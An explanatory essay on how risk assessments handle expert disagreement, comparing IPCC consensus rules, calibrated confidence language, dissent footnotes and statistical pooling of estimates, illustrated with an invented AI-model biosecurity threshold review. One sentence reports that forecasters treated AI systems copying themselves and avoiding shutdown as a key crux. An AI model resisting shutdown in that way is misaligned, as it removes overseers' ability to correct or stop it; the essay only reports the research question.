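# Recording dissent and unresolved expert disagreement in risk assessments

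## What recording a disagreement means in a risk assessment

A risk assessment is a written judgement of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, made to help someone decide what to do. Governments commission them on climate change, chemicals in furniture and the intentions of foreign states, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems write them about their own models. One person rarely knows enough to write one alone, so several experts work together. They often reach different conclusions and then have to choose how much of their disagreement to include.

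In an invented case, a developer asks a review group of ten whether its new AI model has reached a dangerous capability level. The developer's rules describe that level as "substantial help" to a person with basic training in biology who wants to make a known pathogen, and the developer may not release such a model without extra safeguards. Eight members think the model falls short, and two, Rao and Lindholm, think it has reached the level. The chair asks everyone for the probability that it has, and the eight say 5% while the two say 60%.

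The group can now write any of four things:

1. One agreed sentence: "The model has not reached the level."
2. An average: "The group puts the probability that the model has reached the level at 16%." (Eight fives and two sixties make 160, and there are ten members.)
3. A description of the split: "Most members think the model has not reached the level. Some think it has, because they expect an amateur to learn the laboratory work from it."
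4. The minority's view under its name: "Rao and Lindholm do not accept this judgement. They think the model has reached the level, because an amateur could learn the laboratory work from it."

Readers of the agreed sentence couldn't tell this group from one in which all ten members said 5%. The average shows them some doubt, but no member believes 16%, and they can't tell from it that the group split eight to two. The description gives the minority's reason without saying who holds it. The signed version names someone readers can question, and whose view they can check against events two years later. It also gives Rao's employer someone to blame, which is one reason she might prefer not to sign.

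Four approaches to expert disagreement are in serious use. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) works towards one agreed text, with a scale for how far the evidence agrees. Forecasters often prefer pooling, which combines several experts' probabilities into one by a formula. The International AI Safety Report describes where experts diverge. US intelligence agencies have put named dissents in the footnotes of their National Intelligence Estimates, their most authoritative joint judgements.

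The ten reviewers are working from a threat model, which is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what the AI system would contribute. In theirs, an amateur works with a known pathogen, and a chatbot helps at the points where the amateur would otherwise fail. The developer's ruling on whether the model has reached the level is a threshold decision. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a risk threshold as a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risks and triggers specific actions when a risk exceeds it. A threshold decision therefore needs a yes or no from people whose beliefs come in degrees, which makes differences within the group awkward to handle.

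Rao and Lindholm dissent only if they state that they refuse to accept the group's judgement. If they let the sentence stand, the document is a consensus assessment, meaning that all participants have agreed to let its text stand, though the two of them may still think the sentence is false. Expert disagreement is wider than dissent and covers any difference of judgement among qualified people. A virologist at another university who thinks the eight are wrong adds to the expert disagreement but does not dissent, because they are not part of the group. An assessment can therefore contain no dissent even when experts in the field disagree. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, which covers two flame retardants, notes that expert opinion is often broader than consensus documents report.

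### Disagreement and uncertainty

Disagreement between assessors is different from uncertainty, which is what a single assessor does not know. Suppose two groups of ten assessors estimate the chance that a particular model release leads to a serious incident. In the first group, everyone says 10%. In the second, five say almost 0% and five say 20%. Both groups average about 10%, but only the second group disagrees. Its members may each feel quite certain, while members of the first group may be very unsure of their shared estimate.

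The difference between the two groups affects decisions based on the 10% figure. If a safeguard is worth its cost only when the chance of an incident exceeds 15%, nobody in the unanimous group would add it, but half of the split group would. Or suppose the developer plans ten releases, each with the same independent chance of an incident. On the unanimous group's figure, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In the split group, the five members who put the chance per release near zero get almost zero for all ten, the five who put it at 20% get 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and the average of their answers is about 45%. A planner who had only the printed 10% would calculate 65% for both groups.

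Experts can remain this far apart even after extended discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion in 2023 between 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were forecasters with strong track records. By the end, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe (roughly, extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100 was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. The midpoint, about 10%, represents neither group's view.

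Averaging whole distributions produces the same oddity. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), three experts each gave probability distributions for several unknown quantities, and the equal-weight average had two peaks. For one quantity, the averaged curve was high around 0.8 and 1 but low around 0.9, which is hard to imagine any single expert believing.

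Some writers count disagreement as a kind of uncertainty, which is reasonable from the reader's point of view. *Combining Uncertain Estimates* (2013) argues that a decision-maker who relies on two confident but contradictory sources should end up substantially unsure. *This Is What We Don't Know*, on risk assessment with networks of linked probabilities, also lists disagreement between experts among the sources of uncertainty. However, an unsure expert needs to know more about the world, whereas when confident experts contradict each other, someone first has to find out why. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, advises that large differences may reflect schools of thought, and that it may be best to leave such judgements uncombined and work out separately what each would imply.

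A single expert's number can be misleading as well. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die on which one face certainly has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star is one in six if you count only the face you know about, but it could be as high as four in six. In CSET's view, this kind of ignorance outweighs randomness in AI risk. The flame-retardant experts in *Policy relevant Results* had trouble reporting their ignorance because their questionnaire let them tick "very low confidence" but had no box for "I don't know", a distinction they considered very important. Some assessors address this by printing a confidence level beside the probability to show how well supported the judgement is, but this doesn't necessarily show whether anyone disagreed.

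### Four sources of disagreement

It helps to check whether experts actually disagree before asking why. In *Why do experts disagree?*, Deroover, Knight and colleagues (2022) give the example of one source who warns that coffee is bad for the heart and another who reports that it prevents type 2 diabetes. Both could be right, though the reader would still have to decide whether to drink coffee. Debates about AI contain many such apparent disagreements. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to extract arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs on existential risk, but in only 26% of those on AI's effects on human relationships. Koçak and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that the two sides were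 often making claims about different things.

When the disagreement is real, the experts may have different evidence. Perhaps Rao and Lindholm watched a trial in which amateurs used the model for a laboratory task, while the other eight have seen only its scores on written questions. Or all ten may have seen all the evidence, but Rao gives the trial more weight. Experts also differ in background knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Reading the safety literature may increase concern, or people who are already concerned may be more likely to read it.

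The ten might also agree on every test result but hold different causal models, or beliefs about what leads to what. The eight think amateurs fail at the laboratory bench, where hands-on practice matters and written advice helps little. Rao and Lindholm think amateurs fail because nobody is there to tell them what went wrong, and a chatbot can do that. Koçak and colleagues found this type of disagreement between Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers the catastrophic risks overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers permanent control of a superintelligent system impossible. Both agree on the current state of the technology and treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capabilities will arrive slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether the world could recover from a failure.

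Experts can also appear to disagree because they define a term differently. Suppose the eight take "substantial help" to mean that an amateur who would have failed now succeeds, while the two take it to mean that the amateur succeeds in half the time. Then 5% and 60% can both be correct answers to different questions, and the average of 16% is an answer to neither. The term "systemic risks" already has this problem. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that arise when AI changes behaviour, organisations or social structures, and they warn that the European Union's AI Act uses it for the risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* requires a well-defined question in every method of eliciting expert judgement, presumably for this reason.

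Ten people who share their evidence, their causal model and their definitions can still differ over how much risk is acceptable. Suppose they all agree there is a 16% chance that the AI model has reached the level. Eight of them would not delay a useful product over a 16% chance, while the other two think it is far too high when the harm is a pathogen. Their yes or no to a seemingly factual question therefore also depends on which mistake they would rather make. Several developers leaned towards caution in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that they released models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. In *Policy relevant Results*, some flame-retardant experts made an ethical case for restricting or banning the chemicals rather than continuing to use them until there was enough proof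 of toxic effects. More toxicology research would not by itself settle which default is right.

More data can settle a disagreement over evidence, sometimes within a day, since the eight can read the trial. It can narrow a disagreement over causal models if somebody devises a test on which the two sides predict different results, but such tests are hard to devise. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answer would change the mind of one side, and wanted ones that would resolve by 2030. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The institute expected one of its top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the camps. Data cannot settle what "substantial help" means, because the group has to agree on a wording. It also cannot settle how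 much risk is acceptable, which people have to negotiate or someone with the authority has to decide.

Koçak and colleagues measured how often different sources of disagreement arise in discussions of existential risk. They counted only root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers resolved their other disagreements. On average, 40% of these concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values. This is mildly encouraging, since research and the passage of time can help settle disagreements about causes and forecasts. But the speakers were podcast guests rather than members of a review group, none of them had to rule on a threshold, and language models classified the disagreements. Definitions probably matter more in threshold decisions, where people argue about how to apply specific wording. The analysis also suggests why groups misidentify the source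 of their disagreements. Speakers left unstated about 43% of their value premises and 40% of their definitional premises, compared with 9% of their factual ones. A group that writes "some members disagree" in its report may therefore not know which kind of disagreement it has.

Deroover and colleagues add causes of disagreement that lie in the experts themselves, such as weaker competence or a financial interest in the result. A group will be reluctant to report these about its own members. But if the developer pays one of the eight experts, readers have a reason to want to know who took each side.

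### The two questions on which the positions part

People who accept all of this still recommend different documents because they disagree about whether dissent improves the assessment and whether readers can use a recorded disagreement. Rao and Lindholm's objection might lead the other eight to re-examine the trial and find a mistake they had all made. It might also take three weeks and produce a vaguer sentence, or give a weak argument more room than it deserves. A safety board that learns of an eight-to-two split may prepare for both possibilities, or it may pick the side it already preferred.

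A person can answer yes to one question and no to the other. Someone who thinks dissent sharpens the group's work but confuses its readers will want the group to argue hard in private and publish one sentence. If they trust readers but doubt the value of arguing, they could poll the ten members separately and publish all ten answers. The case for having Rao and Lindholm write and sign their objection is strongest for someone who thinks both that the writing will improve the judgement and that the board will know how to use it.

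## The case for one agreed judgement: the IPCC

Under the IPCC's approach, the ten reviewers would keep working until they had a sentence they could all accept. The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988 to inform governments about climate change. Volunteer scientists assess the published literature for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. Their three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and the ways of limiting it. The IPCC's members are countries, whose delegates meet as the Panel to decide whether to accept what the scientists have written.

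### Why supporters want a single text

Governments can't easily pick the expert they like when there is one shared text. *Aspiring to consensus* (Skea, 2025), a talk Skea gave while chairing the IPCC, describes the panel's predecessor, an advisory group of seven people that worked from 1986 to 1990. A government that disliked the group's advice could look for other experts. The IPCC's Fourth Assessment (2007) had more than 450 lead authors and 2,500 expert reviewers, according to publicity quoted in Mike Hulme's *Scientific Consensus-seeking* (2022). Governments had also approved its summary line by line, so a minister who rejected the summary would be rejecting text that the country's own delegates had agreed to.

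Hulme, a geographer at Cambridge, criticises the IPCC's pursuit of consensus but sets out the argument for it fairly. Scientists have authority in public life because they apply shared rules of reasoning, and people who apply the same rules to the same evidence should reach the same conclusion. If they don't, perhaps they haven't tried hard enough to reconcile their views, or personal values have influenced their reasoning. John Houghton, who co-chaired the working group on physical science, took this view in 1990. He admitted that the authors had been unable to accommodate a minority of opinions, but still called the report an authoritative statement of the international scientific community's views.

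Supporters also argue that having to agree makes authors find out why they differ, which a chapter team could avoid if it were allowed to print two opinions. A team that must agree on one sentence has to go back to the trial that Rao and Lindholm watched and decide what it showed. That is plausible, but a team can also choose wording that avoids the disagreement without resolving it. Hulme notes that researchers have paid little systematic attention to how IPCC authors reach agreement.

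A single text also gives readers one judgement to follow over decades. Skea lists the IPCC's successive statements on whether humans are changing the climate. In 1995 the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence". In 2007 the IPCC had very high confidence that the net effect of human activities since 1750 had been warming, and in its Sixth Assessment it called human influence on the warming of the atmosphere, ocean and land unequivocal. If each report had instead printed a range of individual opinions from a new set of authors, readers would have struggled to tell whether differences between reports came from new evidence or from the change of authors.

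### How authors and governments arrive at the text

The procedure stands in Appendix A to the Principles Governing IPCC Work. In the version that the IPCC (2011) adopted in Kampala, it runs like this:

1. Governments and participating organisations nominate experts. The elected leaders of each working group choose lead authors from the lists, aiming for a range of views, regions and experience.
2. The lead authors draft their chapter from the published literature.
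3. Outside experts review the first draft, normally over eight weeks. Governments and experts then review the second.
4. Two to four review editors per chapter, who take no part in the writing, check that the authors have given the comments proper consideration and that genuine controversies appear in the text.
5. The working group accepts the full report without discussing it line by line.
6. The working group's co-chairs draft a Summary for Policymakers. Governments comment in writing, and then their delegates go through it line by line until they approve it.

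When governments accept the chapters, they confirm that the report is comprehensive, objective and balanced, but the lead authors remain responsible for its content. When governments approve the summary, they agree to its wording. The chapters' leading authors advise them during the session to keep the summary consistent with the underlying science.

Line-by-line approval can produce very odd prose. Skea cites the Fifth Assessment, which described emission paths that are "at least about as likely as not" to keep warming below 2°C. But few other scientific documents have had every sentence of their summary tested by people with such different interests.

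Once a report is final, the IPCC also publishes the drafts, the review comments and the authors' responses. Readers can trace an objection through those files, but doing so takes persistence, and a minister's adviser with only an afternoon probably won't try.

### What the rules require when people differ

Under Principle 10, the Panel and its working groups must do their best to reach consensus. If they can't, they settle procedural questions under the World Meteorological Organization's regulations. For reports, they must explain differing views and, if someone asks, record them. Scientific differences go into the scientific document, and differences over policy or procedure go into the record of the meeting.

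Appendix A requires lead authors to identify, from the first draft on, "disparate views" that have significant scientific or technical support, and to give the arguments for them. They must also record scientifically or technically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. If significant differences of scientific opinion remain at the end, the review editors must ensure that an annex describes them.

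On paper, the IPCC gives minority views more room than its reputation suggests, but none of these duties requires the report to name the people who hold them. The lead authors control the final text, so they largely decide which views count as valid. If Rao and Lindholm were lead authors on a chapter team, they would have to persuade some of the other eight that their view deserved recording, and it could still appear without their names.

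Hulme reports that the IPCC's procedures allow formal minority reports on the summaries but that participants rarely use them. All the named dissents that Skea presents come from governments. In a 2007 report, Austria had a footnote added to a sentence on the future share of nuclear power, stating only that it could not agree. In the same report, Tuvalu objected to the phrase "low costs" in connection with forests and cited the page of the underlying chapter that contradicted it. Tuvalu's footnote is more useful because a reader can look up the page and judge who is right. When the Panel accepted its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, Saudi Arabia recorded substantial disagreement with the references to countries' climate pledges, and the United States stated that its acceptance did not mean it endorsed the findings.

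In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC after errors were discovered in the Fourth Assessment. The best known was a poorly supported date for the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers. The Council recommended that lead authors "explicitly document that a range of scientific viewpoints has been considered". The IPCC agreed in *Decisions taken by the Panel at its 32nd Session* (2010), adding that its procedures already clearly required authors to represent differing viewpoints.

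The Panel returned to the matter in Abu Dhabi the following May. Its decisions from that session (IPCC, 2011) note that authors should make every effort to take into account or represent the full range of views in the literature, even contradictory ones. The clause it then adopted is weaker. It requires authors to "consider the range" of views and to express the diversity of the evidence through calibrated uncertainty language, a standard set of terms for confidence and probability. The Council had asked for documentation, which the clause does not require. The Panel did accept a separate recommendation that authors give a traceable account of how they arrived at each rating, which helps readers who look for it.

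These rules still govern the Seventh Assessment, which began in 2023. The IPCC last amended the Principles in October 2013, according to its history of the rules (IPCC, 2026), and last revised Appendix A at the same session (IPCC, 2013). The amendments to Appendix A in 2012 and 2013 dealt with observer organisations' part in reviews and deadlines for correcting errors. Skea's slides from May 2025 still quote lead authors' duties in their 2011 wording.

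The Panel discussed changing the rules in Bangkok in March 2026. According to a collation of governments' views by the IPCC (2026), the United Kingdom wanted formal voting on procedural issues when consensus fails. Saudi Arabia saw no gap in the rules and held that items should not move forward without consensus. India held that without consensus there can be no approval and no report. This seems stricter than Principle 10, which provides for recording differing views. EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok* (2026) reports that the Panel left the review to future sessions. IISD's *Amid Financial Pressures, IPCC Unable to Find Common Ground on AR7 Timeline* describes how the Panel again failed to agree on a timeline for the Seventh Assessment. Requiring consensus on scheduling as well as science can therefore stall an assessment before any scientific disagreement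 arises.

### From evidence and agreement to a confidence level

The 2011 clause relies heavily on the calibrated language. Jessica O'Reilly's *Uncertainty* (2022) explains the guidance for using it, which the IPCC wrote for its Fifth Assessment and used again for its Sixth. Authors rate the evidence behind a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings place the finding in one of nine cells on a grid, where confidence rises towards the corner with robust evidence and high agreement. The team then chooses one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. The grid guides this choice but does not determine it, so the choice remains a collective judgement.

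Skea uses as an illustration a Sixth Assessment finding that the world is making slow progress in aligning finance with the Paris Agreement, and that climate finance flows unevenly across regions and sectors. The finding is labelled "high confidence". If the authors found a moderate number of good studies, nearly all pointing the same way, they would rate the evidence medium and the agreement high, and could reasonably settle on high confidence. If they instead found a large body of strong studies, with a noticeable minority pointing the other way, they would rate the evidence robust and the agreement medium, and could again settle on high confidence. The printed sentence would be identical, although only the second case involves any real disagreement. The label also covers two claims, and experts might be surer of the uneven flows than of the slow progress.

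If the authors can estimate a probability, they use a second scale. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Skea gives the example of a finding that countries' pledges made before the 2021 climate conference would make it likely that warming exceeds 1.5°C this century. An author who put the probability at 70% and another who put it at 95% could both accept "likely".

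If the ten reviewers put "medium agreement" beside their sentence about the AI model, readers would know that some experts disagreed. They wouldn't know whether the split was eight to two or five to five, whether the objectors had seen a trial that the others had missed, or whether the reviewers simply meant different things by "substantial help". "Low confidence" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that hardly anyone has studied a question or that many people have studied it and contradict one another.

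The agreement rating also may not reflect disagreement among a chapter's lead authors, because Appendix A defines it as agreement in the literature. O'Reilly calls what a particular group of assessors brings to the result "judgement uncertainty", and notes that the IPCC generally does not assess it.

### The dispute over the ice sheets

The best-known complaint about IPCC consensus concerns sea level. Ice sheets lose ice through melting and through rapid dynamical flow, in which glaciers slide faster into the sea. The models available at the time of the Fourth Assessment could not represent this flow well, and experts disagreed about how much it might add to sea level rise.

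The IPCC's summary projected that sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s, and noted that this range excluded future rapid changes in ice flow. The accompanying text estimated that the upper figures would grow by 0.1 to 0.2 metres if the ice-flow contribution increased in step with temperature. It added that larger values were possible, but that scientists understood the process too poorly to give a best estimate or an upper bound. A planning document that copied only the range would therefore omit the warning that sea level could rise by more than 0.59 metres.

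James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, blamed "scientific reticence". As Hulme summarises him, the need for consensus led the chapter team to discount new and still uncertain work on ice sheets, which produced a lowest-common-denominator result. "The Limits of Consensus" (2007), by Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues, argued more broadly that governments now needed a full exploration of uncertainty more than another consensus from the IPCC, because the outcomes that matter most for policy may lie in the low-probability, high-damage tails of the distribution. O'Reilly, who later studied the episode with Oppenheimer and the historian Naomi Oreskes, points out that a levee built for the middle of the range is very different from one built for the top.

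The decision to leave the disputed process out of the range is defensible. The IPCC disclosed the omission, and a firm number without a sound basis in the literature would have been a guess published under its name. The same Assessment printed a poorly supported date for the loss of the Himalayan glaciers, and the scandal led to an outside review. A cautious scientist might well prefer a disclosed omission to a poorly supported figure. But a coastal planner still has to choose a height to build to, and a range that omits the disputed process makes a low wall look safer than the experts thought it was.

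The IPCC did change its approach. The guidance for the Fifth Assessment urged authors to report the tails of distributions where they matter for decisions. The first volume of the Sixth Assessment, published in 2021, gave a likely range for sea-level rise by 2100, compared with 1995 to 2014, of 0.28 to 0.55 metres under very low emissions and 0.63 to 1.01 metres under very high emissions. It also warned that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 could not be ruled out under very high emissions, because of deep uncertainty about ice-sheet processes. It gave this second projection low confidence.

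Supporters of consensus can fairly call this a success, since hundreds of authors and nearly 200 governments agreed to include a frightening and disputed number in the summary. It suggests that seeking agreement did not make the 2007 omission unavoidable. But 14 years passed between the two reports, and the new label has the same weakness as the old ones. A planner who sees a number marked "low confidence" still can't tell which experts take it seriously or what they expect the ice to do.

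### Calibrated language as a bargaining tool

Delegates also argue over the calibrated terms. O'Reilly used the published record of the negotiations to follow the online session, held from 26 July to 6 August, that approved the summary of that 2021 report. Saudi Arabia's delegation repeatedly raised the subject. It objected to the word "unequivocally" in the headline statement on human influence, and delegates settled on a version that referred to the atmosphere, ocean and land instead of the climate system. It also preferred to call a cause of warming "main" rather than "dominant", arguing that "dominant" was not part of the IPCC's calibrated language.

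Germany, by contrast, asked why the summary called it only "virtually certain" that land would keep warming more than the ocean surface, when this could be stated as fact. The authors replied that natural variability could temporarily mask the difference in the near term or at low levels of warming.

O'Reilly regards some of this as a cynical use of a scientific tool. A delegation that wants to slow the meeting or weaken a sentence can demand a number or a calibrated term and appear to be concerned about rigour. Some of the demands improved the text or did it no harm, and the authors often kept their wording after explaining it. For example, "atmosphere, ocean and land" is arguably clearer than "climate system". Her account is stronger evidence of delay and haggling than of distorted science.

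The effect on what authors submit may be more serious. O'Reilly cites Scott Janzwood, who found that authors may leave a statement out of the summary because they expect a fight over it. One author told him that having to consider confidence levels for the summary was a "reality check". When authors avoid a disagreement this way, no footnote records it. The statement can still appear in the chapters, where governments scrutinise it less, but most policymakers will never read them. Findings that don't fit the scales, including much interpretive social science, are also unlikely to become "key findings".

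### Whether an assessment should seek consensus

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether agreement among scientists is worth pursuing for its own sake. Boaz Miller, whose work Hulme discusses, proposes three conditions under which a consensus is a sign of knowledge. The parties must share standards of evidence, different lines of evidence must appear to converge, and the people who agree must come from varied social backgrounds. The last condition guards against people agreeing because they are alike. The IPCC recruits widely, which helps with diversity, but its authors come from disciplines with quite different standards of evidence. Hulme also cites an experiment by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues in which similarly qualified experts reached very different conclusions from the same evidence, which is evidence against the view that sound reasoning always ends in agreement.

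Critics of consensus also make practical arguments. John Beatty and Alfred Moore hold that a group whose authority depends on agreement will tend to agree too early. Nicholas Rescher argues that officially recognising minority views can increase public trust by showing that the group heard its dissenters fairly. Others point to courts and parliaments, which reach binding decisions by majority and publish the split without losing their authority. This comparison seems weaker to me than to its proponents, because a court has authority to settle a case however the judges vote, whereas an assessment depends on readers believing that it describes the world correctly.

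Supporters accept part of the criticism. They point out that Houghton never claimed unanimity and that Appendix A requires authors to record valid views that don't fit the consensus. The historian Paul Edwards describes the IPCC at its best as bringing controversy within consensus, so that people who disagree about the answer still agree on a text that shows the range of answers. The Sixth Assessment's sea-level projections come close to this, but the 1990 foreword does not, because it mentions a minority without explaining its views.

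An institution also takes a risk when it presents agreement as the source of its authority. Hulme points out that many of the IPCC's opponents share the belief that proper science ends in unanimity, so for them a single dissenter is enough to discredit a report. Campaigns to manufacture doubt about climate science can exploit this belief. A report that openly included credible dissenters would be harder to attack in this way.

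The case for one agreed judgement is therefore strongest where many lines of evidence converge, as they do on human influence. It is weaker on questions such as the speed of Antarctic ice loss or the effect of thawing permafrost, where Hulme notes that consensus is still hard to reach. He expects it to become harder as the IPCC turns to policy solutions and questions that involve values, and he thinks voting, minority reports and the formal elicitation of experts' judgements may be the only way for the IPCC to stay authoritative. The United Kingdom's 2026 proposal would adopt little of this, since it would introduce votes on procedure but leave the scientific text to consensus.

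## The case for combining experts' estimates into one number

The ten reviewers could pool their estimates without having to agree. Each would write down a probability, perhaps without seeing the others', and a formula would combine the ten probabilities into one. The simplest formula is an average, which gives the 16% in the invented case.

People who favour pooling argue that a decision needs a single probability. A developer either adds a safeguard or doesn't, and whether the safeguard is worth its cost depends on how likely the harm is. A board that receives ten different probabilities still has to act on some number, even if nobody writes it down. If it buys a safeguard that is worth buying only when the chance of harm is above 3%, it has acted as though the chance were above 3%. It seems better to work out the number openly, using a rule that someone chose before seeing the estimates.

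Using a formula also makes the result depend less on who argues most forcefully. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, worry that an agreed group judgement may owe more to negotiation and strong personalities than to evidence. Groups can also understate their uncertainty by dwelling on the points where they agree. Anyone can check a formula, and an analyst can rerun it without one expert to see how much that expert's estimate affected the result. Two IPCC authors who privately put a probability at 70% and 95% can both accept the word "likely", but pooling would include both figures in the calculation.

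### Why averages do well

The mathematical argument is short. Call the experts' estimates x₁ to xₙ, their average c and the true value t. Then:

(c − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − c)²

The left side is the squared error of the average. The first term on the right is the average squared error of the individuals, and the second is the variance of their estimates, which measures how widely they spread around c. The identity follows from writing each xᵢ − t as (xᵢ − c) + (c − t), squaring it, and averaging over the experts. The cross terms cancel because deviations from an average sum to zero. Since a variance can't be negative, the squared error of the average is never larger than the average squared error of the individuals, and the gap grows as the experts disagree more.

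For the ten reviewers, the outcome counts as 1 if the model has reached the dangerous level and 0 if it hasn't. If it has, the eight who said 5% each have a squared error of 0.9025 and the two who said 60% each have 0.16, for an average of 0.754. The pooled estimate of 16% has a squared error of 0.7056, which is lower than that average by 0.0484, the variance of the ten estimates. If the model hasn't reached the level, the reviewers' average squared error is 0.074 and the pooled estimate's is 0.0256.

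This guarantee applies only to the reviewers' average score. In the second case, eight of the ten reviewers beat the pool, because their squared error is only 0.05², or 0.0025. The pool beats the average score only because two people were badly wrong. Averaging also can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. If all ten had said 5%, the variance would be zero and the pool would be exactly as wrong as each of them. Averages are still attractive because nobody usually knows in advance which of ten people will be right, and people who know different things often err in different directions.

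### Linear and log-odds pools

Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and five others put it at 20%. The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities, w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, with weights that sum to 1. With equal weights, it gives 10.05%.

The log-odds pool converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), averages the natural logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back into a probability. The sceptics' 0.1% is equivalent to odds of 1 to 999, and the worried experts' 20% to odds of 1 to 4. The logarithms are −6.91 and −1.39, and their average is −4.15. This corresponds to odds of about 1 to 63, or a probability of about 1.6%.

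Suppose the catastrophe would cost 100 units and a safeguard costing 3 units would remove the risk entirely. At 10.05%, the expected loss without the safeguard is 10.05 units, so the developer should buy it. At 1.6%, the expected loss is about 1.6 units, so the developer should not. Neither probability is any expert's estimate, and the decision depends on which formula is used to combine the estimates, a choice many readers would never notice.

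The linear pool is right if one camp is correct and nobody knows which. If each camp is equally likely to be correct, the probability of catastrophe is half of 0.1% plus half of 20%. The log-odds pool makes more sense if the experts share a picture of the world but have each seen only part of the evidence. It also has an advantage when a new finding doubles everyone's odds, because an analyst gets the same answer by updating the experts' estimates before or after pooling them. With the linear pool, updating before pooling gives 16.8% and updating after gives 18.3%. To choose a formula, the analyst therefore needs to know why the experts disagree, which can't be learned from their probabilities alone.

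The log-odds pool is also very sensitive to tiny probabilities. If the five sceptics had written 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the linear pool would have dropped only from 10.05% to 10.00%, but the log-odds pool would have dropped from 1.6% to 0.05%. A single expert who wrote 0% would pull it to zero whatever the other nine thought. This matters because people may not distinguish such small probabilities reliably. In a survey discussed in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the public's estimates of the risk of human extinction were six orders of magnitude lower when the question asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among experts and forecasters, but the survey hadn't tested them.

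### Why the split matters for what to do next

Averaging can also hide the value of finding out which camp is right. Suppose each camp is equally likely to be right. With no further information, the developer's best choice is to buy the safeguard for 3 units. If a test could reveal which camp is right, the developer would skip the safeguard if the sceptics were right, accepting an expected loss of 0.1, and buy it for 3 if the worried experts were right. The average of the two is 1.55, so the test cuts the expected loss by 1.45 units and is worth running at any price below that.

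If all ten experts had put the chance at 10.05% for the same reasons, this test would be useless because there would be no camps to tell apart. The average is the same in both situations, so readers who are given only the average can't see the reason to run the test.

Real tests are less reliable. If the test identified the right camp nine times in ten, the expected loss would fall only to about 2.5 units, because a reassuring result would still leave a one-in-ten chance that the worried experts were right. Below about 85% reliability, the test would have no value, since the developer would buy the safeguard whatever the result.

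Supporters of pooling can accept all of this and print the ten estimates below the pooled figure. They can also point out that the calculation weighted the two camps equally, as the linear pool does.

### Weighting experts by their record

Equal weights are easy to defend in public, but they give a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. Roger Cooke's Classical Model instead sets the weights by testing the experts. Cooke (2007) says structured expert judgement aims more broadly to treat experts' judgements as scientific data, under transparent rules. He expects experts to disagree when the science is uncertain, and leaves it to the scientific method to bring them to agreement.

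The experts first answer seed questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a low figure that they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high figure that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the low figure, 45% between the low figure and the median, 45% between the median and the high figure, and 5% above the high figure. The accuracy score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss these proportions by chance by at least as much as this expert did.

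Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. For the first expert, one true answer falls below the low figure, five fall between the low figure and the median, four fall between the median and the high figure, and none fall above it, giving an accuracy score of about 0.68. The second expert is overconfident, with three true answers below the low figure, two in each middle band and three above the high figure, and scores about 0.002. The analyst multiplies each accuracy score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, and can give zero weight to anyone below a cut-off. Unless the second expert scores far higher for narrow ranges, the first will have hundreds of times as much weight.

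Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) call the model a key decision-support procedure during the eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, which they date from 1995 to 2018. Other analysts have used it for public health and aviation safety. In a 2017 review, Colson and Cooke cross-validated the method on 33 professional studies from after 2006. They set the weights using some of the seed questions and scored the weighted pool on the others. Supporters of performance weighting rely heavily on such checks because weights are useless if they work only on the questions used to set them.

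Seed questions have to resemble the real question, and these are hard to find for AI risks such as human extinction, which nobody has a record of predicting. They should be easier to find for a threshold decision. Before the results of a laboratory trial are in, an analyst could ask all ten reviewers to predict how many amateurs will succeed with the model's help. After several trials, the developer would know whether Rao and Lindholm's estimates deserve more than a fifth of the weight.

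### When experts hold different causal models

Critics object most strongly to pooling when experts disagree about how the world works. In a 1996 essay, the climate researcher David Keith argued that combining experts' judgements is rarely appropriate in such cases. His main point was that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct.

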